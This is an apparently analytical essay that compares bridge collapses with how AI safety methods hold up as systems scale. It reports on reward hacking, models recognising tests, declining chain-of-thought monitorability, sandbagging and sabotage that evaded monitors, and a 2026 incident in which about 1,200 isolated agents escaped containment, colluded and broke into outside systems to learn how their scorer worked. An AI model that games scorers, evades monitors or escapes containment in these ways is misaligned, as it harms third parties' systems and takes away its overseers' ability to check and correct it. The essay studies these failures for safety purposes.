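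Reinforcement learning also brings a different danger: when a program scores the results, training reinforces anything that raises the score, including cheating, and METR has to check its test runs for this. The amount of compute used for reinforcement learning would make a reasonable counterpart of span if developers published it regularly. OpenAI said in April 2025 that it had used ten times as much for its o3 model as for the one before, and xAI said that July that it had run reinforcement learning for Grok 4 on the scale of ordinary pretraining. Growth at that pace can't last, because a share of total compute that rises from 1 per cent to 10 in a year can't rise tenfold again.

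Epoch AI found that its index started rising nearly twice as fast after April 2024, roughly when reasoning models and heavier reinforcement learning arrived. Reinforcement learning may have driven the acceleration, but reasoning models and other improvements arrived at about the same time.

The number of agents acting together is easy to count for the company that runs them. An agent is an AI system that takes a series of actions, such as running programs or sending messages, to complete a task. Among n agents there are

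n × (n − 1) / 2

pairs that could communicate, which is 45 pairs for 10 agents and 499,500 for 1,000. The work of reading each agent's output grows with n, but the work of following all their possible exchanges grows with its square. Copies of one model also tend to make the same mistakes, so using one to check another catches fewer errors than using an independent checker.

No public data series tracks how many agents companies run together, and METR's time horizon would not show a change in that number. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* quotes METR's statement that none of its original tasks involved other autonomous agents.

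Access means the computers, accounts and money that a system can reach, and authority means what it may do with them without a person's approval. A company can increase both by changing a setting, without retraining the model or changing its score. Neither has an agreed unit of measurement, and most evidence of their growth is descriptive. According to The Indian Express, METR found that people still directed research at Anthropic, but it also saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon play a larger part.

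### Capability relative to the overseer

The quantities that people measure best are the ones least closely tied to a particular danger:

| Candidate | Can people measure it? | Is it growing? | Does it change the main danger? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Yes, if developers publish it | About 5 times a year | Only through capability |
| Capability index | Yes, on an arbitrary scale | 14 points a year | Indirectly |
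| Time horizon | Poorly above 16 hours on the older tasks | Doubles every four to five months | Indirectly |
| Reinforcement learning | Rarely published | Rapidly in 2025 | Yes, towards cheating on the score |
| Number of agents | Yes, inside a company | Probably | Yes, towards joint failures |
| Access and authority | No agreed unit | Probably | Yes, towards direct harm |
| Oversight gap | Barely | Depends on the overseer | Yes, towards unnoticed harm |

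The oversight gap is the difference in capability between an AI system and the people or models that check it. Suppose a system makes a serious error in 20 per cent of the programs it writes, and reviewers miss 5 per cent of those errors. One program in a hundred then goes into use with a serious error. A more capable system might make serious errors in only 5 per cent of its programs, but if they are subtler and reviewers miss 40 per cent of them, two programs in a hundred go into use with a serious error. In this invented example, the risk to users doubles even though the system makes serious errors less often.

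If a company keeps the same model as overseer while new models gain 14 points a year, the gap grows at the same rate. Naam cites a rule of thumb that five points correspond to a doubling of the 80 per cent time horizon, so after a year the new model's horizon would be about seven times the overseer's. If the company instead regularly replaces the overseer so that it stays six months behind, the gap stays at 7 points and the ratio of the horizons at about 2.6, however capable the models become. Human reviewers can't be upgraded in the same way, although AI tools can help them.

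METR (2026) tested this directly by having agents pursue a second task alongside an assigned software task while another model looked for signs of the extra work. The monitor's strength relative to the agent's affected how accurately it detected that work. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) set the goal of finding scaling laws for such monitors, which would provide a formula for the oversight gap, as existing scaling laws do for loss.

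A single number for the gap could still mislead. Checking an answer is often easier than finding it, so a weaker overseer may be good enough for some work. The gap also differs between tasks. A person today may struggle to follow a model's code but judge its research proposals better than the model can.

Access relative to containment is the other plausible ratio. Containment means the barriers that keep an agent within the systems it has permission to use. If a barrier stops 999 attempts in 1,000, the chance that at least one of n attempts gets through is

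1 − 0.999ⁿ,

which is 1 per cent for 10 attempts and 63 per cent for 1,000. More agents make more attempts, and more capable agents make better ones, so a barrier that was ample for one generation of systems can be too weak for the next without anyone touching it.

This ratio is closer to a factor of safety than to span, because it compares a load with the strength that resists it. The oversight gap is closer to slenderness. While the gap is small, reviewers catch most mistakes and the system's ordinary error rate matters most. As it widens, unnoticed mistakes become the main danger, much as buckling replaces crushing as the main way a column fails when it becomes more slender. Growth in the counterpart to span should change the main danger, and the oversight gap therefore meets this requirement better than compute or capability alone does. It does not meet the measurement requirement, so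 developers must use capability as a substitute for now, which works only while the overseers keep pace.

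## How AI safety methods have performed as systems grew

Researchers have tested several safety methods to see whether overseers can keep up with the systems they check. A safety method is like a bridge designer's rule in that its good record covers only the model sizes, capability gaps or tasks on which it was tested. Some methods weakened as systems grew, and others improved. Reading a model's written reasoning, one of the most useful methods, recently worked less well on a model that did better on most other safety tests.

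### Optimising a learned reward

To train a chatbot on human preferences, developers usually show people pairs of answers and train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answer people prefer. They then adjust the chatbot until its answers score highly with the reward model.

The reward model has learned from a limited range of answers. If longer answers were always better within that range, the reward model will also give high scores to very long ones, where extra length no longer helps. Training pushes the chatbot towards such answers, so the reward model soon extrapolates, as engineers did when they applied Hodgkinson's formula to the Dee girders.

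In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how far developers can optimise a language model against a reward model. Collecting enough human judgments would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the standard instead. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its labels. They then optimised a language model against each smaller reward model and recorded how the 6-billion-parameter model scored the results.

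In the simplest form of optimisation, the language model writes n answers and the reward model picks the one it scores highest. The true score followed

R = d × (α − β × d),

where d measures how far the selection has moved the answers from the model's original ones, and equals the square root of ln n − (n − 1) / n. The constants α and β depend on the reward model. The true score peaks at d = α / (2β) and then falls, while the imitation's own score keeps rising. The table shows this for invented values, with α = 1 in both columns.

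| Answers to choose from (n) | True score if β = 0.2 | True score if β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.90 | 1.04 |
| 100 | 1.18 | 1.54 |
| 1,000 | 1.25 | 1.84 |
| 60,000 | 1.16 | 2.16 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.02 | 2.30 |

In the middle column, a developer who stopped at 1,000 answers would have seen only improvement.

Larger reward models had a lower β, so this method worked better as they grew. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then predicted the results for 60,000. Enlarging the language model from 1.2 billion to 6 billion parameters hardly changed the amount of over-optimisation, but they compared only those two sizes. Both models were too weak to manipulate the reward model deliberately. They warned that the formulas might fail for models that could, and advised caution in extrapolating them.

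More preference data also helped, once there were about 2,000 comparisons. But as *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out, the 2022 work gave no explicit law for the amount of data. Training directly on preferences, without a separate reward model, doesn't avoid the problem either. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same rise and fall in such training, using GPT-4's verdicts as the true score.

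### Weaker models supervising stronger ones

Human preferences are a poor guide when people can't tell whether an answer is good, for example if it consists of a million lines of complicated code. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied this problem by putting a small model in the place of the human. They trained the small model on correct answers, let it label new examples, and trained a larger model on those labels, mistakes included. Their models spanned a ten-millionfold range of training compute. They calculated

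share recovered = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor),

where each term is an accuracy and the ceiling is what the larger model achieves when trained on correct answers. If the supervisor scores 60 per cent, the student 70 and the ceiling is 80, the share is a half.

| Task | Share recovered by plain training | As the student grew | What helped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 language tests | Over 20%, often over 50% for the largest students | Rose | Rewarding the student for confidence in its own answers |
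| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest supervisors, over 40% across some small gaps | Fell | Going through models of intermediate size |
| Judging chatbot answers | About 10%, almost never over 20% | Stayed poor | Further training without labels |

The student models beat their supervisors on almost every test, which was not guaranteed. On the language tests, the largest student trained by the smallest supervisor closed about 25 per cent of the gap between the supervisor's performance and the student's full ability. Rewarding the student for confidence raised this to nearly 80 per cent. But training with weaker supervisors worked worst for judging chatbot answers, the task closest to real safety training.

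When the gap between student and supervisor was large, the student often became more accurate early in training and then less accurate as it learned the supervisor's mistakes. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) similarly concluded from theory that the supervisor's quality is the main limit on the student's performance, and that developers should avoid training the student for too long.

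Burns and colleagues found that larger students copied fewer of the supervisor's errors, which is encouraging. They cautioned that human errors may be easier to copy, because models learn so much about people from their training text. That text also contains human-level answers to many of the test questions, so the students may have needed little supervision to produce them. Neither advantage would help on work that no human can do, which is where developers most want to use the method.

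### Oversight across a capability gap

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, varied the gap itself. They made language models play four games, each with an overseer and an attacker who tries to defeat the oversight. From the results they gave every model two Elo ratings, as in chess, one for each role. The overseer's chance of winning is

1 / (1 + 10^((A − G) / 400)),

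where G is the overseer's rating and A the attacker's. They then plotted these ratings against the models' general ability, for which they used ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote on chatbots' answers.

| Game | Overseer's task | Side that gained more from general ability | Estimated success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Find the impostor in a group | Overseer | 13.5% |
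| Debate | Choose the true side of an argument | Overseer | 51.7% |
| Backdoor code | Spot a hidden flaw in a program | Attacker | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Prevent a simulated escape | Overseer | 9.4% |

Oversight looks strongest in the debates, but a judge guessing at random would be right half the time. In the other three games, the success rate is close to the 9.1 per cent that a chess player would expect against an opponent rated 400 points higher. The success rate falls further as the rating gap widens.

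The percentages already allow for nested oversight, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks one stronger still. Suppose that each extra point of general ability adds one point to a model's rating as overseer or attacker, and that the overseer has a 300-point advantage when the two models are equally able. To cover a gap of 600 points in one step, the overseer must beat an attacker rated 300 points higher, and it succeeds 15 per cent of the time. With three steps of 200 points, the overseer has a 100-point advantage at each step and succeeds 64 per cent of the time. But all three steps must succeed, so the overall chance is 26 per cent. Using four steps of 150 points would lower it to 24 per cent. If the overseer has no advantage at equal ability, extra steps only reduce the chance of success.

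The rates at which the two sides improve therefore matter as much as the gap between them, just as whether a column buckles or is crushed depends on how quickly its buckling load falls compared with its crushing load. Attackers gained more than overseers in the backdoor game, which makes its trend look the worst. However, stronger attackers won more often because more of their backdoors worked, and the working ones were no better hidden. Even the strongest attackers won only about half their games against the weakest overseers. The estimate of 10 per cent depends on fitted lines that Engels and colleagues assumed would never level off.

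The researchers had also told the attackers to attack, which may not resemble the behaviour of a model that training has made deceptive.

### Models that recognise a test

A language model may behave differently if it recognises a test, and then even a realistic test provides little evidence about how it behaves in ordinary use. Load tests on bridges don't have this problem, because a bridge bends the same amount under a test locomotive as under a train of the same weight.

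*Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) reported that models' ability to recognize when they are being tested grows with model size according to a power law, in which each doubling of size multiplies the ability by the same factor. Manek (2026), in *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, tested 11 models from three families, with more sizes per family than the earlier study, and found no such general law. Within a family, the trend was often irregular, and sometimes the ability declined as models grew.

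The cues that models use to recognise a test also change as models grow. *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) reports that models with fewer than 14 billion parameters react mostly to a test's format, but the larger of these start to use its content. A correction that disguises the format may therefore stop working on a bigger model. The researchers changed a model's behaviour on about 71 per cent of 200 prompts by combining edits to the prompt with changes to the model's internal activity.

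*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that all six models it examined distinguish tests from real use internally. A simple statistical probe of their internal activity separated the two with a score above 0.7, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The paper also mentions an outside evaluator who declined to assess one leading model's alignment because the model so often wrote that it was being tested.

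The trend is clearer in recent OpenAI models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes results from Apollo Research, which tests models for deception. Astra's written reasoning mentioned being in a test in 41.1 per cent of Apollo's samples, compared with 27.7 per cent for the older GPT-5.5 at the same effort setting. At the highest setting, Astra's figure was 50.6 per cent.

How much this distorts a result depends on how the model responds. If it misbehaves at a rate r when it suspects nothing, and never when it suspects a test, the measured rate is

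(1 − a) × r,

where a is the share of runs in which it suspects a test. At 50.6 per cent, the test would show about half the true rate. In one of Apollo's tasks, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol, the model before it, did so in 36 of 100. That is a fall by a factor of more than 200, which awareness at the reported level could not produce.

But models may recognise more tests than their outputs show. Manek found that internal signs of awareness were consistently stronger than outward ones. Apollo, which had only three days to test Astra, concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence of good or bad alignment.

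### Reading a model's reasoning

A person or another model can monitor a reasoning model by reading its chain of thought, the steps it writes out, for signs of trouble. According to *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025), this works only if, whenever a harmful action requires reasoning, the incriminating part appears in the text in a form the monitor can read. The method fails if the model writes illegibly or can take the harmful action without writing out its reasoning.

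OpenAI released Astra in September 2026 as its most capable widely available model. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra includes less incriminating information in its reasoning than GPT-5.6 Sol and has more control over what it writes there. Forkast, a trade news site, reports control scores of 60.9 per cent for Astra and 16.1 per cent for its predecessor. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform, and sometimes carry out sabotage, without being detected.

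OpenAI found no sign that Astra hides reasoning inside ordinary-looking text, and infers that evasion may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning. But tests by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) suggest that this limit is rising, and that the time horizon for work without any written reasoning may have grown about tenfold.

Longer reasoning seems easier to monitor. In one of OpenAI's tests, telling Astra that a monitor was reading its reasoning could make it write disproportionately little, which occasionally let it evade a monitor that saw only the reasoning. But shorter text does not explain the whole decline in monitorability. The Stack's *Chief Scientist warns over "unchecked alien intelligence"* quotes the system card's finding that monitorability was lower "across most output token lengths", even when the monitor could also see the model's actions.

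OpenAI says that a monitor given only an AI system's actions would still catch many highly destructive ones. It would have trouble detecting subtler cases such as deliberate underperformance, which looks much like unintentional failure.

The cause of the decline is uncertain. Astra reportedly uses a looped design, which passes calculations through the same layers repeatedly so the model can do more work between written words. Forkast presents poorer legibility as a trade-off of this design. OpenAI is fairly confident that it did not directly reward or punish the reasoning text, and quite confident that the architecture did not cause the rise in control. That control grew during reinforcement learning, along with the ability to work without written steps. Experts interviewed by Fortune (2026) worried less about Astra than about other companies taking the design further, until nobody can follow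 a model's reasoning.

Researchers had expected some such trouble. Gizmodo notes that OpenAI staff co-wrote a 2025 paper that called this kind of monitoring valuable but "fragile".

The loss may be partly reversible. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) describes training models to keep more information about their final output in their written reasoning, without revealing what a monitor will look for. This training restored much of the lost monitorability in models whose reasoning the researchers had deliberately made harder to monitor. A model whose reasoning became less informative for unknown reasons would be a harder test.

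### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI tested several models on difficult cybersecurity tasks with some of the usual safeguards reduced. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models got past the controls that isolated them from the internet. They then broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

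METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents found a way to communicate, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Many had received tasks that were unintentionally impossible, and looked for other ways to get a passing score. The attack seems to have been mainly an attempt to learn how the automatic scorer worked.

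The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had to rely heavily on AI agents, which were often unreliable, to read the transcripts. So the exact counts are less certain than the overall account.

Model size would have given little warning. OpenAI says the model mainly responsible was similar in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol. METR describes it as highly persistent, and many copies were running at once.

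The earlier tests probably did not cover group behaviour of this kind. OpenAI intended the agents to be isolated, so testing them individually would have seemed sufficient. It was still developing dedicated tests of communication between agents when it released Astra in September. METR's original time-horizon tasks involved no other agents. Each Mafia game in the study by Engels and colleagues had only one impostor, and the study named debaters who secretly cooperate as a danger it had not examined.

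METR found that the agents together reached milestones that none could have reached alone. Some risked failing their own tasks by running experiments to get information for the others. Testing one agent at a time could not have shown either behaviour.

The breakouts were less of a surprise. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and leaving their test environments. CyberScoop's report on the intrusion dates the start of the behaviour to May. Because these earlier breakouts resembled the final one, the failure was one of oversight as well as prediction. At Tacoma, by contrast, the visible waves were a different motion from the twisting that destroyed the deck.

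OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* claims that the safeguards OpenAI uses in its products would have detected the incident as unsafe. METR did not set out to check the report's claims. If this claim is right, the agents did not defeat OpenAI's full protection, but the tests exposed other people's systems to models running without it.

### Safety measures that improved

Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on most of OpenAI's other safety tests, including some that OpenAI designed after the incident. The figures for blocked actions, warnings and the off-limits system are for the highest reasoning effort.

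| Behaviour in the test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Tried to get round a second model that had blocked an action | 5% | 0% |
| Tried to get round a warning or access barrier | 64% | 19% |
| Attacked an off-limits system during a very hard task | 55.4% | 0% |
| Obeyed improper instructions on a planted message board | 52% | 0% |
| Caused a harmful outcome in simulated office work | 18.8% | 3.4% |
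| Followed an attacker's hidden instructions at least once in 15 attempts | 27.0% | 8.5% |
| Severe misbehaviour flags in 54,218 replayed coding tasks | 73 | 34 |

These results are good evidence that safety does not have to decline as capability rises. OpenAI wrote the tests on blocked actions and warnings after Astra's training finished, so it could not have trained the model to pass them. OpenAI attributes the gains to changes in its training, so greater capability alone may not explain them. To improve resistance to hidden instructions, OpenAI used an automated attacker to find weaknesses during training. Such an attacker can improve along with the models, unlike a fixed set of tests.

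The last row is weaker evidence than it looks, because OpenAI identified misbehaviour in the coding tasks by judging the model's reasoning. If Astra's reasoning contains less incriminating information, the count would fall even with no change in its behaviour. Astra also showed awareness that it was being tested in 9.6 per cent of these tasks, compared with 2.8 per cent for its predecessor. In the tasks where neither model showed such awareness, however, Astra still had about 57 per cent fewer severe flags.

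Astra never attacked the planted target in OpenAI's test, but it did attack outside targets in a broadly similar test by AISI, which shows that a score of zero on one test may not hold in another. AISI also gave Astra hard cybersecurity tasks, but in a simulation where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs (about 12 per cent) when the rules did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when the rules more clearly forbade it. Astra often considered that the setting might be simulated, and AISI does not yet know how far this influenced its actions.

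Developers combine several methods in the hope that one will catch what another misses. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2026) show how much this depends on the methods failing for different reasons. Ten methods that each fail a tenth of the time will all fail together once in ten billion cases if their failures are independent, but once in ten if they share the same weakness. Dung and Mai compared seven training and design methods and tentatively concluded that many of their weaknesses are shared. One shared weakness is that a method may work only up to a certain level of AI capability.

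The comparison excludes testing and monitoring, but the same problem arises there. Evaluators rely largely on a model's written reasoning to estimate how often it recognises that it is being tested. If a later model writes down less of its reasoning, the measured rate could fall even though the model recognises just as many tests. Its good test results would then look more trustworthy than they are.

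## What the collapses imply for AI tests and safety margins

Before developers train or release a more capable AI system, most of their evidence about its safety comes from earlier ones. The bridge collapses suggest why that evidence may mislead them. The argument has five premises and a conclusion:

1. A safety method has worked on every system in some tested range.
2. The next system lies outside that range in at least one respect.
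3. Outside the range, a factor that hardly mattered before can become the main cause of failure.
4. Tests inside the range may give little sign of this.
5. Nobody has a theory, or a test under the new conditions, that would reveal it in time.
6. The next system is therefore more likely to fail than the method's record suggests.

The bridges are the best support for premise 3, since buckling and wind did take over in this way. Their support for premise 4 is mixed, because the waves at Tacoma gave little hint of the twisting, but the chords at Quebec bent visibly for weeks. Premise 5 holds for the twisting at Tacoma but not for the weight of the Quebec steel. Premises 1 and 2 are about AI, so only evidence about AI can support them. The Hugging Face incident is one piece of such evidence, because OpenAI had relied on keeping its agents apart and had little experience of what they would do together.

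A rough formula shows why more tests of the same kind don't remove the problem:

chance of failure = (1 − q) × p + q × c,

where p is the failure rate under familiar conditions, q the chance that a new factor has taken over, and c the chance of failure if it has. After n independent trials without a failure, p is probably below 3 / n, so 300 clean trials put it below 1 per cent. If q is 10 per cent and c is 50 per cent, the chance of failure is still about 6 per cent. A million more trials under the same conditions would only bring it down to 5.

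The bridge record shows that q is not zero, but we can't estimate q from it because nobody has counted the ambitious bridges that stood. Failure also becomes more likely, but not necessarily probable. The Forth Bridge, for example, was ambitious and stood.

### Whether developers would get a second attempt

After each collapse, engineers could study the wreck and build differently. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that AI developers may not have that chance. They say developers can practise only on systems too weak to overpower humanity, and the first system strong enough to do so must already be safe. The bridge collapses are not evidence for this claim, which depends on how capable AI systems will become and what they will try to do.

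Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, of Princeton University, disagree in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect people to adopt AI slowly where mistakes are dangerous, which would leave time to learn from smaller failures. They favour familiar controls such as audits, monitoring and limited access rights. The Hugging Face incident partly supports them, since OpenAI regained control and changed its safeguards, but it doesn't show whether people could recover as easily from a failure by a much more capable system.

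Joshua Achiam, who has led OpenAI's work on mission alignment, wrote on Twitter in 2021 that AI developers should adopt the safety practices of other engineering professions. In 2022 he called for a written specification, perhaps hundreds of pages long, of how a system should behave in each application and how much error is tolerable.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who worked at an engineering firm from 2015 to 2021, replies to Achiam in *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?* By his account, engineers who need a device to work the first time rely on:

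- an exact statement of what it must do, and under what conditions
- a model that predicts its performance from the properties of its parts
- tests that produce measurements to compare with that model, not just a pass or a fail
- a realistic full-scale trial wherever one is possible.

A bridge designer can specify exactly how much traffic and wind the bridge must withstand without falling or swaying more than a set amount. Byrnes asks what the equivalent would be for an AI system that founds and runs a company as Jeff Bezos did. Nobody in 1994 could have specified how Amazon should run a cloud computing business, because no such business existed, and a system that could invent one would be valuable because it could go beyond what people knew to specify. He doesn't think a list of prohibitions of any length would help, because a capable system would find loopholes and nobody knows how to engineer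 reliable obedience to the spirit of the rules.

Byrnes still considers these practices the bare minimum for a system that has to work the first time, but he admits he doesn't know how to apply them to AI. His former colleagues built a component for the Parker Solar Probe that worked on its first trip into the sun's outer atmosphere, where nobody could have tested it beforehand. Like Fowler and Baker at the Forth, they succeeded because they understood their design well enough to predict its behaviour from other kinds of tests.

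One reader suggested aiming for very high reliability on narrow tasks instead. Byrnes answered that a car can be 99.99 per cent reliable on a warm, dry indoor track and still fail at high speed in cold rain. The reply is fair if the AI system will work in unfamiliar conditions. It is weaker for components around the AI that engineers can specify exactly, such as a barrier that should block all traffic to the internet.

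### Many imperfect checks

Sam Bowman, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, doubts that anyone will understand AI systems well enough in time. In *Putting up Bumpers* he proposes relying on trial and error. Developers would train a model and examine it with many largely independent methods, including tests of its behaviour and studies of its internal activity. If they found a warning sign, they would look for the cause, return to an earlier point in training and try again. They would keep monitoring the model after release.

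Bowman expects half a dozen good checks to be enough for systems about as capable as a human expert, but he says his assumptions will probably start to fail for much more capable ones. Engineers who applied Hodgkinson's formula to the Dee girders had no similar statement of where the formula might start to fail.

He also warns that repeated attempts can select for a model that evades the checks. Suppose that a share r of training attempts produce a dangerous model, that the checks miss a dangerous model with probability m, and that they never reject a safe one. Among the models that pass, the dangerous share is

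r × m / (r × m + 1 − r).

If the tests miss 1 per cent of dangerous models, the chance that a model that passes is dangerous is 1 per cent when half of all attempts are dangerous, 8 per cent when nine-tenths are, and 50 per cent when 99 in 100 are. A developer who has had to start again many times has reason to think that a large share of attempts are dangerous, so an eventual pass is less reassuring than a pass on the first attempt. If the changes also make the model better at hiding its faults, the tests will miss dangerous models more often. Bowman thinks a full set of excellent checks might survive thousands of rounds, but two or three checks might fail after a handful.

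AI tests are weaker evidence than proof loads, because a model that recognises a test may behave better during it, while a bridge cannot adapt. Critics can cite this difference against the comparison, but it strengthens the case for caution. Bridge designers could also adapt their designs to the checks. The Dee girders had narrow upper flanges because the accepted formula left out the iron there, and Moisseiff's deck met every requirement in general use. AI developers do have one advantage, because they can copy a model, repeat a test thousands of times and undo the training.

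### Small steps between tests

If each new system closely resembles the last, a new factor is less likely to become dominant without anyone noticing. In August 2026, OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it trained at a smaller scale and checked its safeguards, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026).

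Several developers have written testing into formal policies. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, these policies typically call for tests during training and before and after release. The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, required tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure that also counts improvements in algorithms. It aimed for a sixfold buffer between the level that would trigger a warning and the dangerous level, so after a model passed, the next test would come before the buffer ran out.

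A buffer measured in effective compute works only if danger rises with effective compute. Running a thousand copies of a model instead of ten changes the risks without using up any of the buffer. Small steps also add up, as they did in the girders that led to the Dee Bridge. Developers should therefore compare a new model both with its immediate predecessor and with the systems on which each safety method was first shown to work.

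Byrnes's stronger objection is that if a nuclear weapon of a certain size would ignite the atmosphere, it doesn't help to test one a tenth as powerful and then one twice as powerful as that. This is right if nothing measurable changes until the disaster. But small steps help when the tests track a quantity that moves towards a dangerous level, as an engineer could have tracked the buckling load of longer and longer columns.

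### Proof loads and pre-release tests

AI tests can leave out the condition that matters most, as the official test of the Tay Bridge did by taking place in fine weather. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that a model trained for long tasks failed during limited internal use in new ways that its pre-release tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures and added monitoring of whole sequences of actions before restoring limited access. The limited use served as the realistic trial while OpenAI could still withdraw the model.

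Developers can test containment directly, as engineers test a bridge by loading it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that teams of the company's strongest models continually try to reach the internet, escape their enclosures and contact agents they are meant to be isolated from.

A bridge engineer can apply a proof load heavier than any expected train, but nobody can test a barrier with a more capable model than the best one available. The nearest substitute is to help the attacker. Bowman suggests giving human testers full knowledge of the checks and asking them to build a dangerous model that passes. The checks are inadequate if the testers succeed, but their failure is only indirect evidence of safety, because a model could be dangerous in ways the testers didn't think of.

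### Margins without a factor of safety

A factor of safety is the ratio of a structure's breaking load to its expected load, so both must be measured in the same unit. AI containment has a partial equivalent, because testers can count how many escape attempts a barrier stops. Alignment, the degree to which a system does what its developers intend, has none. If a model deceives users in one test out of a hundred, testers know its failure rate under test conditions, but not what would make it fail badly or how close ordinary use comes to that point. No one has such a ratio for large groups of cooperating agents either.

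OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines "severe harm" as thousands of people killed or badly injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. These figures describe the accidents that OpenAI most wants to prevent, but they don't measure how far a system is from causing one.

Developers who can't measure how safely a model will behave can still limit its access, as an engineer posts a weight limit on a doubtful bridge. OpenAI now trains its frontier models without live internet access. Like Roebling's heavy decks, this gives some protection against failures that nobody can calculate. Such precautions cost money, as the Forth's extra steel did. Help Net Security reports that expanded monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the computing cost of the work it covers. The internet restriction also lasts only until deployment. OpenAI says it depends more on alignment as models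 gain broader access, but it has no factor of safety for alignment.

A safety margin also does little good if the people it restrains can change it. Cooper raised the permitted stresses for the Quebec Bridge when he wanted a longer span. In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its scaling policy around published safety roadmaps and risk reports. Semafor reported that month that the company had dropped its pledge to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate, and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over competitors. OpenAI promises in an essay to "unilaterally withhold further scaling as needed", which leaves OpenAI to decide when to do so.

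Unlike AI companies, Cooper had no rival building a competing bridge, so the comparison is inexact. An AI company that pauses alone may lose its lead to a less careful one. This is a reason to set one limit for all developers, as the Board of Trade did for wind loads on British railway bridges, although its figure was a rough guess.

### Outside assessors

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, promised them "employee-like access".

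NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* describes the terms on which Anthropic let in six METR employees in October. They have company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may dispute in public. They have no access to model architecture, which could matter, given the questions about whether Astra's looped design makes its reasoning harder to monitor. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* adds that Anthropic compared the arrangement to the inspectors whom regulators station in large banks, though Anthropic chose METR and banks don't choose their inspectors.

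OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, sets out their terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*:

| Assessor | Subject | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether monitoring would detect it | Six people for four months; may publish what staff tell them only if OpenAI confirms it or they can establish it independently |
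| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Narrower than METR's own proposal |
| Transluce | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks; no publication of results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | Models' internal workings during training | Mainly serves OpenAI's own researchers |

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seem able to talk to employees. In the same report, Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), OpenAI replies that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. The current arrangements are reasonable for a trial, but they fall well short of what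 Altman promised.

Both companies have described rights to inspect and to publish, but no right to stop a training run. The assessors therefore can't reject a design, as a strong check on a bridge requires. They also can't supply a missing theory. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that Ryan Greenblatt, who helped investigate the Hugging Face incident, said afterwards that there was a lack of good ways to oversee many agents at once. (The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI.) Full access would therefore have helped Greenblatt only in part.

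### Warning signs and the GPT-6.1 Astra decision

At Quebec, Cooper received the warning, but his order to stop adding load never reached the bridge. OpenAI has tried to shorten the path from a warning to a halt. Its staff are supposed to pause a suspicious activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false.

An incident on 20 September tested this system. An agent in training, which was supposed to work offline, used a gap in the network controls to reach a public chatbot. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, the monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes, but the run continued for about two and a half hours more. The Chinese technology news site ITHome reports that OpenAI then suspended training of its most capable models for 11 days and built a control that stops their output within 35 seconds of an order. Most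 of the delay in September came after the alert, however, and the new control works only once someone decides to use it.

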